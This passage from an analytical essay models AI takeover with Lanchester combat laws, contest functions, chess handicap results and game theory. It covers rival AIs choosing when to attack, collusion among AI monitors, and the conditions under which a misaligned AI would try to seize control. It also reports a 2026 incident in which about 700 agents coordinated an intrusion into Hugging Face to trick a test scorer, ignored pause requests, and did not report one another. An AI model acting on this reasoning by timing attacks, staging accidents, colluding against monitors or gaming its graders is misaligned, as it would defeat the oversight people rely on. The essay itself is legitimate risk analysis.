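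Real fighting may fit neither law. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), a study of the Second World War battle of Kursk, treats the exponents as unknown parameters. *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton Combat Model* compares Lanchester's predictions with a computer simulation of soldiers in battle, and finds that extra numbers improve a side's ratio of kills to losses less than the square law predicts. If, for instance, strength rose with the 1.5th power of numbers, about 4,640 ordinary units would match the 1,000 agents.

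An AI takeover might not look like a battle, but it would still matter whether one side can gang up on the other. When a security team finds one rogue agent, hundreds of people may be able to work on shutting it down, as the square law assumes. If a thousand agents each try to deceive a different bank clerk, the contest is closer to a thousand duels.

The agents may also be hard to find, and then the two sides follow different laws. The hidden side aims at opponents it can see, while the other side searches blindly. Suppose 20 hidden agents face 200 defenders. Each agent disables one defender a day, and each defender has a daily chance of 1 in 2,000 of hitting any particular agent. Then

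dA/dt = −(1/2,000) × A × H

dH/dt = −A

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the agents' total losses are H² ÷ 4,000, where *H* is the starting number of defenders. That comes to 10 agents, so the other 10 survive and win. The defenders' tenfold advantage in numbers helps them little because they cannot find the agents. If they could see the agents and were equally effective, the square law would apply, and the defenders would win with about one loss.

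### From strength to a chance of winning

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, even if it is stronger by only 1%. A contest function allows for luck. If S_AI and S_H are the strengths of the two sides, and strength is number times capability, then

P(AI wins) = S_AI^m ÷ (S_AI^m + S_H^m)

The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness* of the contest. If the AI side has half the strength of the human side, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%, when *m* is 1, and 1 ÷ (1 + 16), or 6%, when *m* is 4.

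| Strength of the AI side, compared with the human side | Chance that AI wins, m = 1 | Chance that AI wins, m = 2 | Chance that AI wins, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Half | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| Ten times | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

A contest function removes the sudden jump in the simple version of Grace's model, where the side with more thinking always wins. In the earlier example, 14% of AI thinking serves bad futures and 25% serves good ones, so the bad side would never win under that rule. With a contest function, it wins 36% of the time if *m* is 1 and 9% of the time if *m* is 4.

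Multiplying number by capability treats the two as interchangeable, as the linear law does. If the square law is closer to the truth, strength should be measured as capability times the square of the number. The modeller then has to choose two exponents, one for how much numbers count and one for how reliably the stronger side wins.

Decisiveness depends partly on how the contest is organized. Suppose two sides meet in 11 independent rounds, and the weaker side has a 33% chance of winning each. If it has to win most of the rounds, its overall chance is 12%, about the same as in a single contest with a decisiveness of 2.8. Its chance is 99% if it needs only one win, and about 1 in 177,000 if it has to win all 11.

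People who disagree about AI takeover often have different contests in mind. Soares describes a world in which humans must block every attempt and the AI needs to succeed only once. Skeptics tend to imagine one long plan in which every step has to work. Both sides can judge the AI's strength correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. Repeated attempts are also not fully independent, because a failed attempt warns the defenders.

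People developed Lanchester's laws and contest functions to study wars and other rivalries between humans. Applying them to a contest between AI and humans is an extension, and nobody has measured either exponent for such a contest. The models are useful for identifying which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they can't justify a precise probability.

### Quantity and quality when the forces are AI

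A simple game shows something that Lanchester's laws leave out. In the game, 1,000 simple AI systems compete with one advanced system to steal coins from each other's owners. Each simple system has a 10% chance per turn of stealing one coin, and the advanced system has a 50% chance per turn of stealing 200. Both sides steal 100 coins per turn on average, so they look equally strong.

But the simple systems' total is nearly always between 80 and 120, while the advanced system gets either nothing or 200. If losing 150 coins in one turn would bankrupt either owner, the advanced system has an even chance of winning on its first turn, while the simple systems could almost never take that much in one turn. Greater capability is therefore better when one big success would be enough, and greater numbers are better for a slow, steady campaign.

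Researchers have also applied the square law to real weapons. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ask how AI might change warfare. One of their four competitions is quantity against quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example from the report in which 300 superb autonomous fighters, each able to destroy nine enemies for every loss, face 950 cheaper drones. By the square law,

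9 × 300² = 810,000, which is less than 950² = 902,500

and the drones win. They would have about 300 left and would have lost about 650.

According to ScienceBlog's article, the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but this follows only if the square law is exactly right. Under the linear law, the 300 fighters are worth 2,700 drones and win with about 190 left. Even by the square law's measure of strength, the drones are only 11% stronger, so a contest function with a decisiveness of 1 would give them a 53% chance of winning.

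Which law applies also determines which side gets better value for money. RAND's researchers estimate that an advanced Chinese jet with a pilot would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. If each jet had the ninefold advantage, three robotic fighters could match it under the square law, for about 64% of its price, but the linear law would require nine, for almost twice its price.

The report's historical case is the Me 262, a German jet fighter of 1945. It had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51D, but three P-51Ds for every Me 262 would have been enough to overcome it. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent.

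If a similar limit applied to AI takeover, a small group of misaligned agents would have little chance. But the limit comes from aircraft designed by people with similar knowledge and factories, so it may not hold for an opponent that does science much faster than people do. RAND's scenarios also assume that humans command both sides. In those scenarios, AI mainly helps the side with more machines, because robots need no trained pilots and commanders can accept losing them. A misaligned AI that controlled factories could also have more machines.

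Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a contest function for two countries that are racing to build superintelligence. The leading country's chance of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ (delta) is its lead in capability, based on things like computing power and research progress, and σ (sigma) stands for uncertainty about the technology. This version uses the difference between the two sides instead of their ratio. If we take Δ to be the logarithm of the ratio of their strengths, it becomes the earlier formula with a decisiveness of 1 ÷ σ. The paper's examples use values of 0.1 and 0.2 for σ, which would correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5. A country with half its rival's strength would then have a 0.1% or 3% chance.

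A small advantage also matters less when uncertainty is greater. In the model, a country that pauses to make its AI safer falls behind one that keeps racing. If the two started equally capable, the racing country wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% when it is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues conclude that countries have more reason to race when they are confident about how to build superintelligence. They chose these values for illustration, and the race is between countries, so the paper is not evidence about the odds in a fight between humans and AI.

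### Chess without a queen

Chess offers some actual measurements of how far skill can make up for missing resources. Its rating system is itself a contest function. A player who is *d* points ahead should score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

on average, counting a draw as half a win, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* is an amateur's account of playing against Stockfish 14, a chess program rated about 3,550. The amateur's estimated chance of winning an ordinary game was 1 in 1.3 million. But Stockfish could not reliably beat the amateur when it started without its queen. When it was missing only a rook, the amateur needed about 50 games to win one.

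This makes resources look very important, but Stockfish is a poor test because it chooses its moves as if its opponent will also play well. A player without a queen will lose to a perfect opponent whatever it does, but a program that allows for its opponent's mistakes can set traps.

Programmers have since built Leela, a chess program that learned to play with missing pieces by practicing against software that imitates human players. Lc0, the project behind it, estimated that an early version playing without a queen performed at around 1,800 on the website Lichess, the level of a decent amateur. Later versions improved a great deal. A post in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, lists the results of the grandmaster Nikita Petrov, whose Lichess rating for fast games is 2,900.

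| Petrov's games against Leela without its queen | Petrov won | Drawn | Leela won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela moved first | 21 | 15 | 79 |
| Petrov moved first | 21 | 16 | 36 |

Leela won 115 of the 188 games. The contrast with Stockfish suggests that the weaker side's chances depend on what it has practiced as well as its general skill. Someone who tested an AI in ordinary conditions might badly underestimate how well it could do when it starts at a disadvantage.

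The results also fit a contest function that uses the ratio of strengths. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman advises the side with less material to avoid even exchanges, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The difference is one in both cases, but the ratio is worse at 5 to 4.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for 14 handicaps and includes comments from players. One had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life. Against the chess engine Leela playing without its bishops and knights, they drew once and won after about nine games, by trading pieces until Leela had few left. They concluded that superhuman skill is worth much more when there are many moves to choose from. If this is true outside chess, people could weaken a misaligned AI by limiting what it can do, even if they could not make it less intelligent.

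The author suspects that the data is biased in Leela's favor, and one person who played more than a thousand games distorts part of it.

Chess could make an AI's chances look too good for several reasons. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, each player starts with 39 points. Leela without its queen still has 77% of its opponent's material, whereas a misaligned AI might start with a tiny fraction of humanity's resources. Leela also has a perfect model of the rules and can play as many practice games as needed, but no AI can rehearse a takeover in the real world. People might also have months to respond to some kinds of takeover, and more time seems to help against Leela. One player quoted by Kaufman did well against it in slower games but found one-minute games "ridiculously difficult".

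In other ways, chess could understate the AI's chances. Leela has to start at once, in full view and with fixed pieces, whereas a misaligned AI could wait for a better moment, hide, recruit people or copy itself. It could also make many moves for each one its opponent made. Chess players also can't invent new pieces, but MIRI and Soares expect a superhuman AI to do roughly that with technology.

I would not use this evidence to estimate how many soldiers or dollars a chess queen is worth. But it counts against the views that greater intelligence always wins and that it can never overcome a large material disadvantage.

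### Capability compared with whom?

Petrov played without help. With Stockfish to consult and a queen's advantage, he would almost certainly have won nearly every game. Humans resisting a takeover would also have tools, so AI Impacts considers it unclear whether misaligned agents would have a large advantage at the tasks that matter.

Giving people AI tools can greatly change the odds that a contest function predicts. Suppose that 1,000 misaligned agents face 10,000 people, and that each agent is as effective as 100 people without tools. The agents are then ten times as strong as the people, and with a decisiveness of 2 they win 99% of the time. If AI tools make each person 20 times as effective, the people are twice as strong as the agents, whose chance of winning drops to 20%. The tools reduce the agents' relative capability from 100 to 5 without changing the agents themselves.

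This works only if the tools are loyal. Otherwise their strength moves to the other side of the formula.

 

The task itself may also limit relative capability, because extra thinking helps little where there is no *headroom*, or room to do better than people already do. If agents think 10,000 times as fast as people but can do a job only nine times as well, their relative capability in the formula for that job should be nine.

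Missing information is probably one limit on what greater capability can achieve. According to ScienceBlog, RAND researchers note that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have. No amount of computing power can guarantee that reports from many sensors will be combined into one picture in time, either. A defender with cheap decoys could therefore confuse a much cleverer attacker. Misaligned agents could also use decoys to hide from people, so this limit does not always favor humans.

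People who expect AI to win reply that a lot of headroom in some tasks, such as designing weapons or breaking into computers, would be enough, because an attacker can choose where to attack. This is a fair answer to the examples of forks and tic-tac-toe, where there is little room to improve. But a takeover probably also requires persuasion, secrecy, logistics and production, and the attacker cannot skip whichever of these has the least headroom.

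A single AI that was better than any human at everything might still lose to a human side with a different specialized AI for each task, just as the winner of a triathlon would lose a relay race to a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. How much this helps the human side depends on whether specialized AIs keep their lead over general-purpose models, which have tended to improve at many tasks at once with each new release.

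### Is there always a level of capability that is enough?

Some critics of Grace's 2022 essay argued that it matters little whether a slightly superhuman AI could defeat humanity, because developers will not stop there. People want to solve very hard problems, such as preventing all diseases, and competition makes other goals harder over time. For example, winning an election is more difficult when the other party also has a brilliant AI to place its advertisements. The critics concluded that developers will keep building more capable systems until one of them is able to take over.

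The contest function supports this argument if the rest of the world stays the same. With a decisiveness of 2, an AI side 4.4 times as strong as the human side wins 95% of the time, and one ten times as strong wins 99% of the time. Unless headroom runs out, enough capability will raise the AI side's chance of winning to any level short of certainty.

One reader replied that the level of capability an AI needs to take control will rise over time, because people will get better at controlling AI systems and can use some of them to keep others in check. The reader compared AI systems to soldiers. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. Yet no modern soldier can take over even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too.

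Doubling the strength of both sides doesn't change the result of the contest function, so the outcome depends on which side grows faster. Suppose the misaligned agents start with a tenth of the human side's strength. If their strength doubles every year and the human side's grows by 50%, they catch up after eight years. If the growth rates are swapped, the agents fall further behind every year, even though they become much more capable.

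Humans may not be safe even if the agents' strength relative to theirs stays constant. At a tenth of the human side's strength and a decisiveness of 2, the agents have about a 1% chance of winning each contest. With one independent contest a year, the chance that they win at least once in 50 years is 39%. If their relative strength instead fell by 10% every year, the total chance would be about 5%, however long the contests continued. Humans can therefore be fairly safe in the long run even if the risk never reaches zero, but only if their defenses improve faster than the agents do.

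Defenses could improve quickly. A failed takeover attempt would show people which methods to watch for and would probably bring more money and stricter rules. Attackers now need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but RAND's researchers think AI could help programmers remove many flaws before anyone uses the software. But the AI systems that guard a network would also become targets, and an attacker who took over the one that monitors security might gain access to everything.

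The human side would also have to adapt as fast as AI improves, and laws and institutions usually change much more slowly. Humans would depend more and more on AI systems for defense. If a thousand trustworthy systems of equal capability opposed each misaligned one, making every system more capable would not help the misaligned one. Developers would first have to know how to build those trustworthy systems, so the moving-target reply depends on at least partial success with alignment.

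## What changes if the AIs, or the humans, are divided?

A count of misaligned agents measures their strength only if they are on the same side. Agents with conflicting goals may fear one another as much as they fear people. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that copies of one model may bargain as a single party. The number of groups that act together can therefore matter more than the number of agents.

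Even copies of the same AI may not share a goal. They do if each wants the world to contain more paperclips, but not if each wants a high score on its own task, although those goals conflict only when one copy's success lowers another's score. Updates can also turn versions of one model into rivals. If a system wants blue paperclips and its retrained successor wants red ones, each loses if the other wins, however much code they share.

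### An army in four parts

Under the square law, an army's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. If an army of *N* splits into four equal groups and the enemy fights them one after another, the groups' strengths add up to

4 × (N ÷ 4)² = N² ÷ 4

which is a quarter of the strength of the united army.

Suppose 1,000 misaligned agents face 600 equally effective units on the human side. Under Lanchester's square law, the agents win with 800 left if they fight together. If the human side can fight them one group at a time, in four groups of 250, it beats them all with about 330 units left. Under the linear law, splitting up does not increase the agents' losses, and they win either way.

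The square law gives this result only if the groups fight one at a time. If all four attack at once, humans face the same 1,000 attackers as before, even if the groups have never communicated. Division helps humans when the groups attack at different times, get in each other's way or fight each other.

### Rival AIs in a hurry

A slow takeover gives an AI time to gather money, knowledge and allies, but it also gives developers time to build rivals. One simple model of this dilemma assumes that every AI agent wants to fill the universe with its own favorite thing, so only one of them can succeed. An agent has to beat humanity and then beat the other AIs. Let *P* be its chance of beating humanity if it attacks now, and *N* the number of AIs that exist by then, including itself. If all the AIs are equally likely to win the final war, then

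chance of final success = P ÷ N

Both numbers rise while the agent waits. *N* can also be adjusted for strength. Early AIs with a head start have fewer effective rivals, but later AIs may have fewer bugs and better training.

In the next table, *P* starts at 1% and *N* at 1, and the two grow at different speeds.

| Years the agent waits | Final success if P doubles every year and N grows by half | Final success if P grows by half every year and N doubles |
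|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.42% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 0.08% |

When the agent's power grows faster than the number of rivals, it should wait 6.6 years, until it is sure of beating humanity. Its chance of final success is then 6.8%, and waiting longer only adds rivals. When the number of rivals grows faster, the agent's chances are best on the first day, so it should attack immediately even though it will fail 99 times out of 100. It should still attack immediately if its starting chance is one in a million.

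A fast plan can also be better than a certain one. Suppose the agent in the middle column had another plan that would reach a 50% chance of beating humanity after three years and never improve. The agent's chance of final success would be about 15%, more than twice its chance with the plan that was certain to beat humanity.

An agent might instead try to slow the arrival of rivals, for example by staging an accident that frightens people into restricting new AI. Suppose the agent in the last column does this in year 3, and the plan halves its chance of beating humanity but slows the growth of *N* to 20% a year. By year 13 its chance of final success is about 2%, twice what it would have had on the first day. If the slowdown comes in year 6, the chance never gets back to 1%, even if the plan doesn't reduce the agent's chance of beating humanity.

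The model implies that the weakest AIs would be the most impatient, especially versions that their developers were about to replace. People would see AIs informing on each other, and many failed attacks and acts of sabotage, before any AI was strong enough to win. These would warn them of the danger, which many stories of a slow, secret takeover leave out. But many attacks that are each unlikely to succeed are dangerous together, because the small chances add up unless people's defenses improve after each failure.

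### Would the rivals bargain or wait?

The model's weakest assumption is that only one AI can get what it wants. Suppose two equally strong AIs have beaten humanity. They could fight, which would give each a 50% chance of getting everything, or they could split everything equally. An AI that considers twice as many paperclips exactly twice as good would value these options equally if fighting caused no losses. But if the war destroyed a fifth of the resources, each AI would get only 40% of the original total on average by fighting, so both would prefer to split.

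The AIs would still have to trust each other to keep the agreement. The model represents this as a game in which each AI either waits or attacks the other first. The table shows one AI's payoff, roughly its percentage chance of final success.

| This AI's choice | The other AI waits | The other AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 10 |
| Attack | 51 | 20 |

Each AI does slightly better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20 instead of 50. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. People can often escape such dilemmas because a court or a government punishes whoever breaks an agreement to cooperate. The AIs might have no such enforcer except another AI that wanted to defeat them both.

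But this result depends on a one-point difference in payoffs. If the payoff for attacking an AI that waits were 49 instead of 51, two AIs that trusted each other would both do best by waiting, though each would have to be about 91% sure that the other was waiting. AIs might get this assurance in ways that people cannot, for instance by inspecting each other's code or jointly building a successor that serves both their goals. Nobody knows whether this would work between systems that were trying to deceive each other. An AI that was growing more slowly than its partner would also have a growing incentive to attack.

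If the AIs did cooperate, they would be more dangerous to people than any one of them alone. Suppose that eight AIs each have a 3.4% chance of beating humanity alone, and that pooling their knowledge would give them a 40% chance together. If they split the winnings equally, each could expect 5% of the total on average, compared with at most 3.4% for an AI that attacked alone, so each would have a reason to keep quiet and keep growing.

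An AI might also wait without making any agreement, because being replaced may not be a total loss. An AI that expects to get 2% of what it wants by doing nothing, because its successor will share some of its goals, should not give that up for a 1% chance of getting everything. An AI that only cares about its current task has no reason to worry about its successor. If only a few companies can afford to build such systems, rivals will arrive slowly, as in the middle column of the first table. A lack of failed attacks would therefore be weak evidence that no AI was planning one.

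Rivalry could lead some misaligned AIs to side with humans temporarily. If the AI that beats humanity would also become strong enough to destroy its rivals, those rivals have a good reason to help people stop it. As an invented example, suppose the human side has a strength of 30, four AI factions have a strength of 10 each, and decisiveness is 2. If the factions attack in turn, assume that the fights are independent and don't change anyone's strength.

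| How the factions behave | Chance that AI wins a given fight | Chance that humans lose to any of them |
|---|---|---|
| All four attack together | 64% | 64% |
| Each attacks alone, in turn | 10% | 34% |
| Each attacks in turn while the other three help humans | 2.7% | 10% |

People lose whichever AI faction wins, so the last column is the one that matters to them. Dividing the AIs reduces the danger by much less than the drop in a single faction's chances would suggest, unless the factions work against each other.

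### Fighting people one group at a time

People are also divided, into countries, companies, professions and political parties. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) calculate how much this could harm them. They model a political struggle between people who want to stop AI from replacing humans and a movement that wants to let it. The opponents are therefore mostly people too, and the battles are over things like lawsuits, strikes and new laws. Applying the model to misaligned AI goes beyond its original subject, but the same problem arises if an AI can deal with one country or company at a time.

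The pro-human movement has *m* equal parts and its opponent has *n*. The opponent's total strength is *s* times the movement's. One part from each side fights at a time, and each side's odds of winning the battle are proportional to the strength of its part. Each battle moves a front line one step. The movement wins the struggle if it pushes the line *n* steps forward from the start, and loses if the line moves *m* steps back. If we write ρ (rho) for sm ÷ n, which is how strong an opposing part is compared with one of the movement's own, the movement's chance of winning the whole struggle is

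q = (1 − ρ^m) ÷ (1 − ρ^(m+n))

when ρ is not 1. Park and Tegmark also add a term for whether attack or defense is easier. If defense is easier, each side tends to win battles on its own side of the starting line.

Suppose the opponent is four times as strong as the movement but is divided into ten parts. The next table gives the movement's chance of winning, calculated from their formulas. In the columns with an advantage, the favored side in a battle has double the odds of winning it.

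| Parts in the pro-human movement | Defense favored | Neither favored | Attack favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 2% | 39% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8% | 35% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 6% |

When neither attack nor defense has an advantage, splitting the movement in two lowers its chance of winning from 60% to 39%, and splitting it into five makes defeat almost certain. The united movement does well because its opponent is so divided. If the opponent also united, the united movement's chance would fall to 20%.

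An advantage for defense hurts the movement in this example because it has to win most of its battles on the other side's ground. Whether an AI takeover would be similar depends on what the humans are trying to do. An advantage for defense should help them if they only have to keep what they have, but it should hurt them if they have to attack by finding agents and removing them from millions of computers.

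Unity is best only against a strong opponent. If the opponent were half as strong as the movement and still had ten parts, a united movement would win 95% of the time and one with two parts 99%. Each extra part lets the movement survive another lost battle, which helps more against weak opponents than having stronger parts. In reality, independent groups can also protect the human side from a shared mistake. If every country used the same AI system for defense and that system were misaligned, they would all lose their protection at once.

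Park and Tegmark then ask why groups that would benefit from uniting might not unite. In their model, every member must give something up now to unite, the benefit of winning comes later, and any member can veto the plan. In the column where neither side has an advantage, uniting two parts into one raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points. A member should therefore agree only if winning is worth at least 4.7 times what it gives up. People who care little about the future, or who expect AI to harm only others, may not value winning that much.

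Misjudging the opponent's strength can have the same effect. If members think the opponent is 40 times as strong instead of four, they will think even a united movement has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and see no point in giving anything up to unite. If they think the opponent is very weak, they will expect to win without uniting. So both exaggerating and dismissing the power of AI can keep people divided.

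Park and Tegmark describe several military campaigns as evidence that division matters. In 1796, Napoleon had 38,000 soldiers in Italy against 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians, and he defeated the two armies separately. The square law can explain this. If the two opposing armies had been equal in size to each other and as effective as his, he would have lost to both together but narrowly beaten them one after the other.

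Their example from the Second World War is harder to explain by division alone. In North Africa, 36,000 British troops defeated 150,000 Italians, whose positions were too far apart to support one another. Under the square law, the Italians would have lost to equally effective troops only if they were split into at least 18 parts, so the British must have had other advantages, probably including the ability to move faster. The examples were also chosen to illustrate the theory, so they don't show how often the more united side wins.

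### When AIs keep watch on other AIs

People will probably need AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because there will be too many agents for people to check. How well humans fare then depends on whether the monitors side with them or with the misaligned agents. Mohseni models this as a competition between aligned and misaligned variants of AI, each spreading in proportion to the resources it keeps.

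A misaligned variant keeps the share x_a of its resources that an aligned variant would leave to humans, so it has an advantage unless someone penalizes it. Monitors detect it with probability *q* and then take away a fraction σ of its resources, so its expected loss, or *sanction*, is σq. It can spread among aligned variants if σq is smaller than x_a.

Now suppose the monitors come from the same AI population, and misaligned monitors never report misaligned variants. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population and q₀ is the detection rate when no monitor is misaligned, then

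q = q₀ × (1 − z)

The more misaligned variants there are, the fewer of them get caught. The two variants spread equally fast when σq equals x_a, which happens at

z† = 1 − x_a ÷ (σq₀)

This is a *tipping point*. Below it, misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over.

For example, suppose aligned variants leave humans 10% of their resources. With no misaligned monitors, the monitors catch 40% of misaligned variants and take half of what they have, so the expected sanction is 20%. The tipping point is

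z† = 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 50%

If 40% of the population is misaligned, the sanction is 12%. Misaligned variants then keep 88% of their resources and aligned variants keep 90%, so the misaligned share shrinks. If 60% is misaligned, the sanction is 8%, and the misaligned share grows until no aligned variants are left.

| Share that aligned variants leave humans | Expected sanction with no misaligned monitors | Tipping point |
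|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 75% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |

In the last row, misaligned variants can take over no matter how few there are at the start. This could happen if AI systems became better at hiding and the detection rate fell by half. Aligned variants are easier to displace if they are more generous to humans (third row), so an arrangement that gives people more also needs better enforcement.

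Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch. In the example, the sanction would then stay at 20% however large the misaligned share, and misaligned variants would die out even if they started as the majority. This is good advice, but it may be hard to follow if the only systems able to understand a capable AI are others of the same kind.

The tipping point also depends on misaligned monitors protecting one another. If they had conflicting goals, they might report their rivals, as the model of impatient AIs predicts. In the example, if a misaligned monitor were half as likely as an aligned one to report a misaligned variant, the sanction would never fall below 10%, and there would be no point beyond which misaligned variants took over. Whether misaligned AIs would report each other therefore matters for both models, and an incident in 2026 provides a little evidence.

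### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on their ability to exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study the records, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

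The agents had different tasks, many of them impossible, and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They thought Hugging Face might have information about how the scorer worked. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents also organized themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents looking for weaknesses while others searched for passwords or coordinated the work. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results could help the others. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached some goals that its members probably could not have reached alone.

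Treating these agents as 1,200 separate opponents in a contest model would therefore be a mistake. Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting agents that are already running as one way a population can grow, and they give this incident as an example. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack soon joined in.

OpenAI writes that the swarm of agents was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. In rare cases, agents refused to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical. The group also relied on a few coordinators, and activity fell sharply after the coordinators' runs ended on July 12.

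Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to other agents' misconduct, but none did so. This counts somewhat against the hope that misaligned AIs will expose one another, and it is worrying for any plan that relies on ordinary agents to report misconduct. But nobody had assigned these agents to be monitors, and some could see no way to contact a human.

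AI systems with that job may do better. OpenAI tested its current monitoring system on the records and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this result probably overstates how well they would have done at the time.

The investigation itself shows how hard it is to find independent monitors. The investigators had far too much material for people to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran the same model. The investigators found no sign that their AI assistants had lied to them but could not rule it out.

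The incident is much weaker evidence about whether AIs with conflicting goals would cooperate. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped all of them and harmed none. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 listed getting information about the scorer as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping the others. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work together in some situations, which may have made them more likely to follow each other's requests.

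The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take control of the future, and the attack did not improve their scores. They were running without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a later test, OpenAI found that the normal ChatGPT setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

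In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. The attack resembles the early failures that the model of impatient AIs predicts, but the agents were not racing to defeat humanity before their rivals could, as they are in the model. A more direct test of the model would be to give agents tasks in which one can succeed only if another fails, let them communicate in a secure environment, and check whether they still help each other.

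## When would a misaligned AI choose to fight for control?

The models of contests and divided sides mostly describe what happens once a fight has begun, but a misaligned AI that could fight might choose not to. The chance that it takes control by force is therefore

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

A contest function estimates an AI's chance of success if it tries to take control. That chance also affects whether the AI tries, because an AI that expects to lose has less reason to. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, in which the AI's chance of success would be 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. If the AI knows its chance and tries only when it is above 60%, it tries only in the third world, so the overall chance of a takeover is a third of 90%, or 30%. Multiplying the one-in-three chance of an attempt by the average chance of success, 50%, would give only 17%.

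### When is trying better than not trying?

An AI that compares its options will attempt a takeover if it expects more from trying than from not trying. Suppose that, by its own standards, success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and its best peaceful option is worth 0.6. If *q* is its chance of success, it should try when

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 > 0.6

which means when its chance of success is above 60%. For other values, the threshold is

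q* = (peace − failure) ÷ (success − failure)

| Change to the example | Value of success | Value of failure | Value of peace | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Humans offer a better peace | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| A peaceful AI has a 50% chance of being shut down | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| A peaceful AI has a 90% chance of being shut down | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 6% |
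| Failure is worse than shutdown | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 73% |
| The fight would ruin part of what the AI wants | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 75% |

An AI that expects developers to shut it down anyway has little to lose, so it may try to take control even when it will probably fail. An AI that doesn't fight now can still fight later, so one that behaves well today may just be waiting for a better opportunity.

If an AI knows its odds, a small improvement in defenses can prevent an attempt. In the original example, lowering its chance of success from 65% to 55% would lower the chance of a takeover from 65% to zero. In practice, people would not know what peace was worth to the AI. If they thought any value between 0 and 1 was equally likely, the chance of an attempt would equal the AI's chance of success, *q*, and the chance of a takeover would be *q*². An AI with a 50% chance of success would then take over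 25% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would take over 1% of the time. But an AI that overestimated its strength would try more often than this, and fail more often.

### What the AI has to want, and be able to do

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith lists the conditions that must hold for a takeover attempt to be rational for an AI.

The AI has to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them. It must also consider plans for taking over. If someone asks you for coffee, they wouldn't expect you to think of conquering the world to make sure they get it, and you would reject the idea at once if it occurred to you.

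To choose to fight for control, an AI must care about what happens in the world, and care far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. If it only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes, a takeover that needs a month is pointless. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the usual arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the whole future. Training an AI to make money over the next year doesn't obviously give it goals that extend that far.

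Finally, the best takeover plan has to be more attractive than the best peaceful option. Carlsmith divides this comparison into five factors, which fit the simple formula fairly well.

| Factor | What it means | Where it enters the example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without takeover | How good the AI's best peaceful option is | The 0.6 for peace |
| Ambition | How much the AI values the world it would control | Raises the value of success |
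| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing | Lowers the value of success |
| Chance of success | The AI's own estimate of its odds | *q* |
| Aversion to failure | How much it dislikes trying and failing | Lowers the value of failure |

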